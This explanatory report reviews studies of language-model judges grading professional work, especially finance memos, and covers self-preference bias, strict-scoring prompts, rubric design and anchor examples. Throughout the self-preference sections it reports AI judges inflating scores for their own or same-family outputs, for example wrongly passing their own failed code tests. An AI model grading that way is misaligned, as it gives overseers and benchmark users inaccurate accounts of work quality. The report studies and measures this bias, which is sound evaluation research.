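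Differences this small may be noise. The judges graded half of the benchmark's 7,347 verdicts, so each gap depends on about 1,220 of them. If a judge disagrees with the experts on a fifth of these, the standard error of a gap is about √0.2/√1,220, or 1.3 percentage points. If its errors were independent, a judge that favoured no model family would still have an index of about 2 on average. The figure is probably lower in practice, because a judge may make the same mistake on all three answers to a task. Claude's 5.0 still stands out, but an index of 1 is hard to distinguish from an index of 2. The gaps also combine all four fields, so they don't show how evenly a judge treats finance reports.

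### Does more reasoning make a judge less even-handed?

Wang and colleagues found that increasing reasoning effort from low to high raised the bias index of every judge except o3. The index rose from 1.8 to 5.0 for GPT-5 nano and from 0.6 to 3.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. GPT-OSS-120B's gap for o3 rose from −1.0 to +1.6, more than its gaps for the other two systems. The researchers suggest that more thinking may increase self-preference.

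Other results in the same benchmark point the opposite way. Turning reasoning on reduced the index from 2.9 to 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2.4 to 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from 5.0 to 3.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's index fell from 5.1 at minimal effort to 1.8 at low effort, then rose to 2.3 at high effort. The researchers tested only OpenAI's judges at several effort levels, so the results don't show whether long reasoning makes other companies' judges favour models from their own family. A little reasoning seems to make judges fairer, but it is less certain that a lot of reasoning does harm.

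For the benchmark, the researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, with high effort for physics, chemistry and style criteria and low effort for the rest. This combination had an index of only 0.5, but they picked it after seeing the results on the same data. When it graded reports from many more models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 led the finance tasks with 63.7% and 60.9%, and the best model from another company reached 54.3%. OpenAI's lead may be real, but experts had checked the judge only on o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, so we don't know whether it grades reports from Google's or Anthropic's models fairly.

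### Five models grade one another on merchant risk

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, five judges (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar) each described what makes a merchant a very low, low, medium, high or very high risk in the payments industry, with examples such as grocery stores and telemarketers. Each judge then scored every set of descriptions, including its own, from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each judge's score for its own text with the average score the other four gave it.

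Gemini scored its own text 0.77 points higher than the other models did, Grok 0.71 higher and Sonar 0.21 higher. GPT-5.1 scored its own text 0.33 lower, much like Claude. When the researchers replaced the models' names with labels such as "Expert 4", these differences shrank by 25.8% on average but kept their direction.

These figures include each judge's general leniency. If Gemini scored everyone's text 0.5 points higher than the other judges did, only 0.27 of its 0.77 points would be self-preference. GPT-5.1 and Claude were the closest to the human experts, so their low marks for themselves may reflect general strictness.

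The sample is also small, with one set of five descriptions from each model. The judge was prompted to make ten scoring passes itself and report their mean and spread, so the ten scores may not have been independent. Polish also counted by design, since the rubric's highest band for rationale quality, 9 to 10, is labelled "Polished".

*FrontierFinance* excluded its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from one analysis because the model seemed to over-score its own work, but kept Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same family. The judge missed about the same share of the human graders' deductions for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5.4, so these rough averages show no sign that it favoured its own family.

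### Eight judges rank the same medical answers

The clearest evidence on recent models comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients, then ranked all the answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers measured bias by how many places higher a judge ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did.

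All eight judges ranked their own answers higher, by an average of 1.22 places. The average ranks in the table are derived from the study's published averages and win rates.

| Model | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other seven | Bias (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

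Ansari and colleagues note that Opus 5 wrote the best answers overall but had only the fourth-largest bias, and conclude that self-preference doesn't follow quality. But Opus 5 could hardly have shown a larger bias, because the other judges already placed its answers about second. It could raise them by one place at most, and it did so nearly every time.

Rankings can also show a bias that scores don't. Terra gave low scores in general, and it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. Yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. GPT-5.1 also gave itself low marks in the merchant-risk study, but it could still have ranked its own text near the top.

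The researchers repeated the test on 200 questions with the authors' names visible, and the average bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. In the merchant-risk study, by contrast, the bias was larger when names were visible. Both studies found that most of the effect remains when names are hidden, so removing names from memos before grading is an easy precaution, but it does not solve the problem.

Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that ranks its own answers higher than the seven other judges do could be right. The study therefore measures disagreement between judges more directly than it measures error. For GPT-5.6 Sol to be right, though, all seven other judges would have to be underrating its answers considerably.

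### Self-preference with yes-or-no criteria

Breaking a grade into yes-or-no questions ought to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check. One set contained writing instructions such as "no commas", and the other contained tests that a piece of code must pass. For each judge, they took the criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly passed them:

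self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most judges had a ratio above 1 on the writing instructions, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the twelve. The effect was much stronger for code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 30% and 17%, a ratio of 1.8.

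GPT-5 is good at programming, so its mistakes may be harder for anyone to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failure as Claude's. The difficulty of spotting its mistakes therefore explains only part of the effect.

They also used HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against human-written criteria that are often subjective. They measured how many points a judge added to each model's score, relative to a reference and to the judge's own average leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave itself 10.9 extra points, GPT-5 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear bonus. The reference was the majority verdict of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, so the figures don't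 show how far the judges departed from physicians.

Family preference was less consistent. Gemma 3 4B also gave two larger models in its family 8.5 and 5.8 extra points. GPT-5 wrongly passed GPT-OSS-120B's failures more often than those of unrelated models, but gave it an overall score 1.5 points lower than expected from GPT-5's usual leniency.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

Judges may favour their own work because they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly claimed its own work and 0.72 when it didn't. On HealthBench the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, and on the writing instructions the difference was too small to be certain. But recognition may not be the cause, since a model that finds a piece of code convincing may be more likely both to claim it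 and to pass it.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation. A model's perplexity on a text measures how poorly the model predicts the words, and it tends to be low for the model's own writing. If familiarity explained the whole effect, judges would treat their own answers the same as other models' answers with equally low perplexity. Among the answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 0.94 on the writing instructions and 1.03 on HealthBench, but still 1.48 on code. Familiarity could therefore explain most of the effect for some kinds of text, but not for code.

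Shared mistakes fit the code results better, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when checking the code. The judges on BFF-Bench likewise marked more wrong answers as correct when they had written them.

Judges from different model families also make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues examined criteria that every model had failed, where the only correct verdict was "no", so any agreement beyond chance had to come from shared errors. Five judges from different families agreed more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on the writing instructions and 0.15 on code.

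### A taste for one's own kind of polish

Each model has habits of layout, phrasing and tone, and a judge may score text that shares its own habits as better professional writing. Self-preference would then partly be leniency towards polished writing, with a larger bonus when the style matches the judge's.

The best evidence that style contributes to this bias comes from Chen and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" or humorous style. After the attractive rewrite, Llama-3.1-8B's bias towards its own answers (DBG) fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. After the humorous one, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Some bias remained in both cases, so content probably matters as well.

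Rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers, which would lower a poor judge's DBG even if it did not favour its own style. To check that the meaning had survived, the researchers plotted numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting, and the two sets overlapped heavily. This overlap rules out wholesale changes in meaning but not small ones, such as a lost qualification or a corrected figure.

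The HealthBench results give less support to the idea that judges mainly like their own way of writing. If they did, their self-preference should be strongest on criteria about communication quality. Pombal and colleagues found no more self-preference on those criteria than on criteria about accuracy. They did find more in conversations whose theme was communication, but that estimate is very imprecise, with odds anywhere from 1.1 to 38 times as high.

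The effect of length on self-preference also varies between tasks. On code, the self-preference ratio rose from 0.9 for a judge's shortest answers to 5.3 for its longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. In the medical study, judges showed less self-preference on unusually long answers to single questions but more on unusually long conversations with patients.

A direct test would separate who wrote the content from who wrote the prose. GPT and Claude could each write a valuation memo, then rewrite the other's memo in their own style without changing a claim. Both models would then grade all four texts. If the GPT judge adds 6 points whenever the prose is GPT's, even when the valuation is Claude's, it prefers its own prose. If it adds them only when the valuation is GPT's, it shares GPT's assumptions or mistakes. Experts' scores would show how many of the extra points the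 texts deserved. A preference for its own prose would also affect how the judge grades human analysts, favouring those who use the same model to tidy their writing.

### Outside judges, panels and human-written rubrics

Using a judge from another company prevents a model from approving its own work, but an outside judge can still treat candidates unevenly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when none of the candidates came from its family. An outside judge is also hard to find when every major company's model is a candidate. Giving each candidate a different outside judge could introduce a larger bias. On *ProfBench*, GPT-4.1 marked about 5 points too high on average and Claude Sonnet 4 about 7 points too low. If these errors carried over, having GPT-4.1 grade Anthropic's reports and Claude grade OpenAI's would give Anthropic an advantage of about 12 points, far more than most estimates of self-preference.

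A panel of judges from several families avoids this problem if every judge grades every candidate. Averaging also dilutes self-preference, so a 4.6-point bonus like the one GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench would add only 0.9 points to a five-judge average. But a candidate with no judge from its own family on the panel, such as a small company's model, would get no bonus and would still be at a slight disadvantage.

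Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different families that decided by majority vote. On code, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.2 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On the writing instructions, none of the improvements was statistically significant. Voting removes favouritism peculiar to one judge but not errors that several judges share. Whenever the panel wrongly passed GPT-5's code, at least three judges had voted to pass it, so at least two from other families had made the same mistake.

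They conclude that the accuracy of a panel's members matters more than the variety of their model families. Their statistical analysis doesn't support this well. It relates the make-up of a panel to the average self-preference of its individual members, not to the self-preference of its majority verdict, and panels with more accurate members had more self-preference on that measure. A bank would be safer choosing accurate judges from different families and checking the panel's verdicts than assuming that either accuracy or variety is enough.

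Human-written rubrics remove a different source of favouritism, because a model that writes a rubric may choose criteria that suit its own reports. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for long research reports, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on all four of the benchmark's measures, by far the best result. But a judge can still favour its own work when it applies a human-written rubric. Humans wrote the HealthBench criteria, and GPT-5 still gave itself extra points. In the medical study, taking the rubric away barely changed the bias (1.26 places without it, 1.22 with it).

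Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree also reduced self-preference on the writing instructions. In finance, this could remove the most important criteria, because judges may agree that a memo has a risk section but disagree about whether it identifies the risk that matters.

Having experts grade a fairly large sample of memos from every candidate's family would show which judges treat families unevenly and by how much. If a judge disagrees with the experts on a fifth of the criteria, the experts would need to give roughly 1,250 verdicts on each of two families to detect a 5-point difference between them with reasonable confidence, since the standard error of the difference is then about 1.8 points. With 40 criteria per memo, that is about 31 memos from each family, or somewhat more because verdicts on the same memo aren't fully independent.

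## Do strict instructions and finer rubrics correct inflated scores?

Strict instructions can lower a judge's scores without helping it tell sound work from faulty work. Finer rubrics help more, mainly when each criterion states the figure or fact a correct answer should contain. If a rubric only lists topics, the judge can give high marks to a polished memo that covers them all but gets the valuation wrong.

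### What a strict-scoring prompt contains

A strict-scoring prompt can combine four instructions:

- Start from a low score and add points, instead of starting near the top and deducting them.
- Quote evidence from the work for each point given.
- Cap the total after a material error, for example at 50 out of 100 if the valuation is more than 5% out.
- Ignore style.

Telling the judge to start from a low score mainly reduces *a*, the excess that all work receives. Asking for evidence makes it harder to award points on a general impression, although a polished memo has plenty of sentences to quote. The instruction to ignore style is meant to reduce *b*, the bonus for polish, but a judge may be unable to follow it if the prose affects its verdict in ways that its explanation doesn't mention. Capping the score of work that contains an error helps only if the judge finds the error.

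The judge that was more lenient toward polished writing gave the sound, plain memo 75 and the faulty, polished one 80. The table shows how two kinds of strictness would change those invented scores.

| | Sound, plain | Faulty, polished |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70 | 50 |
| Judge, ordinary prompt | 75 | 80 |
| Judge, every score 20 points lower | 55 | 60 |
| Judge, cap of 50, error found | 75 | 50 |
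| Judge, cap of 50, error missed | 75 | 80 |

Subtracting 20 points from every score changes the judge's average excess from 17.5 points to −2.5, which nearly removes the leniency on average, but the faulty memo still scores higher than the sound one. At a pass mark of 60, the result is worse than before, because the sound memo now fails and the faulty one still passes. The cap corrects the order only if the judge can already detect the mistake.

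In Sudjianto and Lau's test on financial reports, a strict judge accepted fewer wrong answers than a lenient one, but giving the judge the correct answers made a much larger difference. The lower false-pass rate doesn't show how many right answers the strict judge rejected.

Strict instructions can also make a judge penalise good work. This may have happened with the CFA judge, whose prompt ruled out subjective partial credit, and with Kumar and colleagues' judge, whose prompt told it to look for errors. But something other than the wording could explain the harshness in both cases. A fair test would run the same judge on the same work with an ordinary prompt and a strict one.

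### Telling the judge how many low scores to give

Another way to force low scores is to specify how common they should be. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They had it rate each S&P 500 chief executive's 2024 performance from 1 to 5, given only the names of the executive and the company. One scale used labels from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding". The other defined each score as a fifth of the group, so that 1 meant the worst 20%.

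On the second scale, the model put about 0.2% of the roughly 500 executives in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next. That is one person in the bottom fifth, where there should have been about 100. When the model rated five executives in one prompt, it put 0.8%, or four people, in the bottom fifth. A random group of five has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing nobody from the bottom fifth, so the make-up of the groups can't explain the shortfall.

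Defining the scores as fifths also raised the average rating, from 3.41 to 3.57, although a model that followed the instruction would average 3. Rating executives in groups widened the spread of scores but raised the averages further. Because the prompt contained no performance data, an uncertain rater might reasonably stay near the middle, but uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the ratings leaned upward. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to rate high from writing about business leaders, which tends to be positive.

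A second experiment compared the ratings with a better standard of quality. GPT-5-mini wrote applications at five levels of quality for three entry-level jobs, and a separate instance of the model rated them without knowing the intended level. When it rated one application at a time on the labelled scale, it mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated them in groups of five on the fifths scale, it put roughly 20% in each category, as instructed. The table shows how far its ratings were from the intended quality, in points on the five-point scale.

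| Scale | One at a time | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Fifths | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

In groups of five, the two scales were about equally accurate, although only the fifths scale produced the right number of low scores. Comparing applications side by side reduced the errors, while prescribing the distribution mostly changed the spread of the scores. The experiment also doesn't separate substance from polish. In the published examples, the weak application is one long, vague sentence and the strong one is crisp and full of technical terms, so a judge that graded only style would have done well.

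The model rated best when it had numerical data. In a third experiment, it rated online workers who had typed out text from images. It saw each worker's result on one of ten pages, along with the mean and standard deviation for all workers. It spread its ratings across the five categories almost as instructed, even when it rated one worker at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, its ratings were about 9 points closer to the workers' true performance than those of human supervisors with the same information. The humans raised their ratings by nearly 10 points when the worker's bonus depended on them, but the model didn't.

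A bank might therefore do better to give its judge the average and spread of past expert scores than to tell it to be harsh. The benefit could be smaller for memos, which lack the numerical result the workers had. A fixed quota of low scores would be riskier, because a judge that has to fail two memos out of ten will fail sound work if all ten are sound.

### Yes-or-no criteria and partial credit

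Partial credit gives a judge somewhere to put work that sounds right but is incomplete. Whether removing it makes grading more reliable is one of the questions in *ResearchRubrics*, a general benchmark of 101 research tasks with 2,593 human-written criteria. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, gave each criterion a weight *w* from −5 to 5. The judge's verdict *m* is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The total is

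score = sum of *w* × *m* over all criteria / sum of the positive weights

Nine human annotators and three model judges graded 303 reports from three AI research products. When the possible verdicts were "satisfied", "partly satisfied" and "not satisfied", agreement between the judges and the humans, measured by macro-F1, was 0.53 to 0.57. It rose to 0.72 to 0.76 when the researchers counted "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

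Much of the gain may come from having fewer labels, which makes agreement easier. If all verdicts were equally common, a grader that guessed at random would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, a 17-point gap with no difference in skill. The researchers also obtained the yes-or-no verdicts by merging labels, so the result doesn't show how the judges would have answered a yes-or-no question.

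Merging the labels made the marking stricter, which again lowered the scores without changing the ranking. All three products lost 6 to 8 points, with Google's falling from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's from 66.4% to 59.7% and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. Merging them may still be worthwhile, because people and judges can dispute a clear yes-or-no question more precisely than half a mark.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding a few short examples of what would count, such as the name of a relevant study, raised yes-or-no agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifications and examples lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, so longer criteria are not necessarily finer. Sharma and colleagues think the expansions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the human-written criteria.

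### Subtracting points for faults

Most rubrics reward what a good answer contains, but some also subtract points for faults. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) does this in law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. For each criterion, the professionals first chose one of six levels of severity, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight from −10 to 10. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information needed to apply it. A rubric couldn't penalise the same mistake twice.

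Suppose a rubric for the valuation memo has positive criteria worth 50 points, and the faulty memo earns 40 of them, or 80%. Adding a criterion worth −10 for a valuation that contradicts the memo's own inputs lowers the score to (40 − 10)/50 = 60% if the judge notices the contradiction. Such a penalty makes the rubric stricter but doesn't help the judge notice errors, so a judge that misses the contradiction still gives 80%.

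On 101 of the tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.59). This is encouraging for yes-or-no grading of professional work, but the figures combine law with finance and positive criteria with negative ones, so they don't show whether the judge missed more faults than the experts did.

### Criteria that state the right answer

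A criterion such as "calculates leverage of 4.2 times, within 1%" gives the judge a value to compare with the answer, which "calculates the company's leverage" does not. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes criteria with expected values for financial research questions. The system breaks each question into what an answer must deliver and divides 100 points among those items. GPT-5.6 Sol then researches each expected value, which must come from a cited source or a calculation that the system ran. Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and recalculates the values. More than half of the points must go to what the question asked for, and a person steps in if a rubric fails the checks.

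If several accounting or valuation conventions are defensible, the rubric can accept a different value for each, as long as an answer doesn't mix them. This addresses a weakness of single reference answers, which allow only one value even when an accountant could treat the item in two ways, as in the lease question.

The researchers compared the system with five other rubric generators on BigFinanceBench, a set of 50 finance questions with expert rubrics. Three judges scored eight models' answers under every rubric. Kendall's tau measures how consistently two rubrics put pairs of answers in the same order, from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement).

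| Generator | Expert criteria matched by topic (%) | Matched by topic and value (%) | Kendall's tau with expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 65.1 | 32.5 | 0.488 |
| TICK | 74.1 | 20.5 | 0.522 |
| RocketEval | 70.2 | 22.2 | 0.499 |
| Qworld | 91.8 | 24.1 | 0.423 |
| EvalAgent | 89.9 | 24.2 | 0.491 |
| FinAutoRubric | 77.7 | 60.8 | 0.616 |

Qworld covered nearly all the topics in the experts' rubrics, but its ranking of the answers was the furthest from the one those rubrics produced. FinAutoRubric covered fewer topics but stated far more of the values, and its ranking was the closest. The values don't fully explain the difference, since TICK stated the fewest and came second. On two other finance benchmarks, FinAutoRubric's ranking was not clearly better than its strongest competitor's.

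Scores under FinAutoRubric's rubrics still differed from scores under the experts' rubrics by 19 points on average. The judges and the answers were the same, so the difference came from the rubrics. On the *FrontierFinance* spreadsheets, the judge scored higher than human graders by about as much, though the 19-point average includes differences in both directions. When a judge scores too high or too low, its rubric may therefore be part of the reason.

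The values stated in a rubric also have to be correct. In a blind comparison of 45 pairs of rubrics, three analysts employed by the developers preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21. Three of the expert rubrics contained errors. One listed two of Intel's divisions as having declining revenue in 2024, when both had grown. A judge applying this criterion would mark down a correct report, much as the judges in *No Free Labels* rejected correct answers when the reference was wrong.

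The analysts also disagreed about what a rubric should reward. One wanted most of the points on the final answer, while another wanted credit for each step so that a response wouldn't lose all the marks for one mistake. They criticised some of the generated rubrics for putting 75 points on one result or accepting errors of up to 1% where the answer should be exact. Even when a rubric states the expected value, its writer must still decide how to divide the points and how much error to accept, and both decisions affect how severe the score is.

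### Rubrics with many levels

The quality of analysis is often a matter of degree, which yes-or-no criteria record poorly. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) grades research reports on a 100-point scale. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China developed it with other financial institutions and universities. Each report has its own rubric, with 4 to 6 broad dimensions and typically 12 to 16 finer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge, and the rubric makes up 80% of the final score. The other 20% is split equally between whether the cited pages support the report's claims and how authoritative and recent the sources are.

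The judge and the experts differed by 12.2 points on average, less than the 15.4 points between experts. Both figures are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the judge was lenient. They come from 36 evaluations of reports on 15 questions, after the researchers had removed cases where the experts agreed very poorly. Different model judges were within 5.8 points of each other, but this consistency doesn't show that their scores were right.

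Systems that scored low on factual questions often scored respectably on reports. xAI's Grok 3 DeepSearch answered 10% of the English factual questions correctly and scored 56.4 on English reports. Qwen's research product got 2.5% and 51.6. Li and colleagues call this an "illusion of competence", in which a professional tone hides factual weakness. However, the questions and reports were different tasks, and the factual questions gave no partial credit. Experts would have to check the facts in the same reports to show how much the judge over-scored them.

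Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their benchmark of 100 questions. All six AI systems scored highest on open-ended criteria, which accept any well-supported conclusion, and lower on criteria that require a specific answer. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six, scored 86.5% on open-ended criteria, 70.3% on numbers and 68.6% on other facts. Open-ended criteria may be easier to meet, or judges may score more generously when they have no specific answer to check against.

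### Replacing "sound valuation" with three checks

A rubric for the short memo might contain the criterion "The memo presents a sound valuation", worth 100 points. A judge would have to decide for itself what makes a valuation sound, and a confident paragraph about "disciplined perpetuity growth" might persuade it. Three narrower criteria leave less room for this:

- The memo values the business at $1,667m, within 1% (60 points).
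- Its cash flow of $100m for next year matches the company's published forecast (20 points).
- It supports growth of 3% a year with a cited forecast of long-run growth in the company's market of at least 3% (20 points).

The first criterion accepts anything from about $1,650m to $1,683m, so the faulty memo's $2,000m fails in either style. If both memos meet the other two criteria, the sound one scores 100 and the faulty one 40. Polished writing can't earn the faulty memo the other 60 points unless the judge misreads a number. To apply the second criterion, the judge needs the company's forecast, because the memo alone doesn't show whether the figure was copied correctly.

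A fourth criterion requiring the memo to divide by 0.06 would penalise the faulty memo twice for one mistake, which *PRBench*'s rules forbid. A firm that wants to give credit for method could instead assign some of the 60 points to the divisor. The first criterion also assumes that the committee has settled on a discount rate of 9%. If the committee would accept 8% or 10% with good reasons, the rubric should list the value that each rate implies, and the judge should check that the memo's rate and value match.

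### What a checklist leaves out

The sentence "The company remains exposed to higher interest rates" satisfies the criterion "discusses the risk of higher interest rates". A stricter criterion could require the memo to state how much value the business would lose if the discount rate rose from 9% to 10%. The value would fall from 100/(0.09 − 0.03) ≈ $1,667m to 100/(0.10 − 0.03) ≈ $1,429m, a loss of about $238m, or 14%. A memo that only mentions the risk can't meet this criterion, but a memo could meet it without explaining whether the risk should change the recommendation, which is what an investment committee most needs to know.

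A long list of small criteria can also reward an unfinished analysis. One analyst who reviewed the generated rubrics objected to an expert rubric that gave half its points to an answer that stopped halfway and delivered nothing usable. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's products tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. The longer reports may have met more of the criteria, or the judge may have been more likely to mark a criterion as met after reading more text on the subject.

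The more serious faults may be ones that the rubric doesn't list. Suppose the company's main patent expires in four years and the memo doesn't say so. The memo can pass all three valuation checks even though it wrongly assumes that cash flow will grow forever. Someone who knew about the patent could add a criterion for it, but the rubric might then be useless for the next company.

A final criterion such as "The memo contains no other material error" covers these cases in principle, but to apply it the judge must give the same broad, unaided verdict that the rubric was supposed to replace. It is safer to have the judge list possible problems for an analyst to check, and to award no points when it finds none.

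## Do anchor examples and deliberately bad memos calibrate a judge?

Anchor examples can bring a judge's marks closer to the experts', but a badly chosen set can pull every score towards the examples. Deliberately bad memos are more useful for testing a judge than for correcting it. Researchers have tried both methods on other kinds of work, including essays, radiology reports and spreadsheets, but nobody appears to have published a trial on investment memos.

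### How anchoring works

An anchor example is a piece of work shown with the score it received, such as a memo that got 50 points, whereas a rubric describes in words what deserves 50. Suppose a bank has 40 old memos. Several analysts score each one independently, without seeing the judge's scores, and write down their reasons. The bank picks five memos that range from poor to excellent and puts them in the judge's prompt with the analysts' scores and reasons. The judge then grades the other 35 twice, once with the anchors and once without, and the bank checks which set of scores is closer to the analysts'.

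The five anchors can't count in this comparison, because the judge has already seen their scores. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) follows the same rule, setting aside 20% of its 97 human-scored short stories as possible anchors and keeping the other 80% to check the judge. The researchers grouped the possible anchors by their scores and took typical stories from the groups, so that the anchors would represent different levels and kinds of quality.

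A judge can't tell from a score alone which features earned it. The judge prompt in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) therefore gives each anchor separate human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the faulty, polished memo, the analysts might write: "50 points. The layout is clear, but the memo divides by 0.05 instead of 0.06 and overstates the value by 20%."

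Anchors may also lead the judge to reward polish if all the high-scoring ones are polished and all the low-scoring ones are plain. A better set would include a plain memo with a high score and a polished one with a low score. In principle, this could reduce both the bonus for polish, *b*, and the excess that all work receives, *a*. The published trials of anchors didn't vary polish in this way, so the idea is untested.

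### How one example can move every score

Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, used a judge to evaluate a financial advice assistant. When they added an anchor example for a single score level, such as an answer worth 4 points, the judge's scores for unrelated answers shifted. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) give no figures for this case in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, but it led them to test how other parts of a prompt affect scores.

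The study's ordinary prompt listed the rubric's levels from 1 to 5 and contained no reference answer. The study kept the answers the same and changed the prompt in three ways: listing the levels in descending or random order, replacing the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or adding a reference answer labelled with a score. Five judges graded 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench and 2,001 from FLASK, which are general benchmarks with human scores, plus 640 from two smaller sets. The table shows the percentage of BiGGen Bench scores that changed for the strongest judge and the smallest judge.

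| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels in descending order | 23.6 | 46.2 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 34.9 |
| Letter grades | 18.2 | 30.5 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 33.0 |
| Reference answer labelled 5 | 45.5 | 36.5 |

Most of the changes were small. Descending order moved GPT-4o's scores by 0.29 points on average, and by about 1.2 points when counting only the scores that changed. The researchers ran the judges at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. But unlike Lukassen and colleagues, they didn't measure how often an identical prompt produces a different score, so some of the changes may be noise.

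Changing the layout of the scoring prompt can raise or lower a judge's agreement with human scores. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.567 with the ordinary prompt, 0.584 with the levels in descending order and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Roman numerals lowered Qwen3-32B's correlation from 0.542 to 0.514. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts such as descending order or letter grades. Because the gains are small and differ between judges, a bank would have to test a layout on its own judge and then use that layout for every memo it compares.

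The score attached to a reference answer had a more regular effect. When it was anything from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the answer they were grading a similar score. References scored 5 didn't cause this distortion, and they produced some of the highest correlations with human scores on both benchmarks. The researchers therefore recommend using only full-mark references.

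That advice may not apply to anchor memos. Unlike an anchor memo about another company, a full-mark reference gives the judge a good answer to the question it is grading, which helps for reasons unrelated to calibration. The references also differed in source, since the benchmarks supplied the full-mark ones and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker ones. Still, the pull towards a labelled score is a good reason to use more than one anchor. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret images, gives its judge several scored examples because a single one led to too many identical scores.

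### Zero, one or several anchors

*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports mixed results from an early trial of anchor examples with student essays. Giving ChatGPT one low-scoring and one high-scoring example raised its correlation with a human rater from 0.36 to 0.65 on one writing task and from 0.28 to 0.50 on another. Llama received only one example because it failed to respond to longer prompts. Its correlation with the same rater fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on the first task and rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.52, on the second. Two examples may be better than one, but the different results could also be due to differences between the models.

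*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compared types of anchor on 1,753 general questions with four answers each. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if it gave the best answer the highest score, with no ties. GPT-5.4 succeeded 71.7% of the time without an anchor, 72.4% with a good answer as the anchor and 73.8% with a bad one. The 71.7% figure has a margin of error of 2.1 points, so these gains are barely distinguishable from chance. An anchor from a different category of question did as well as a good one from the same category, which suggests that anchors mainly help the judge use the scale consistently.

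Averaging eight scores for each answer helped much more, raising the success rate to 81.5%. Adding the bad anchor then made almost no difference (81.7%). But GPT-5.4 itself scored the anchors, so they could make the judge more consistent but couldn't give it an expert's standard. A bank would use anchors mainly for that standard, so we can learn little from this trial about their value there.

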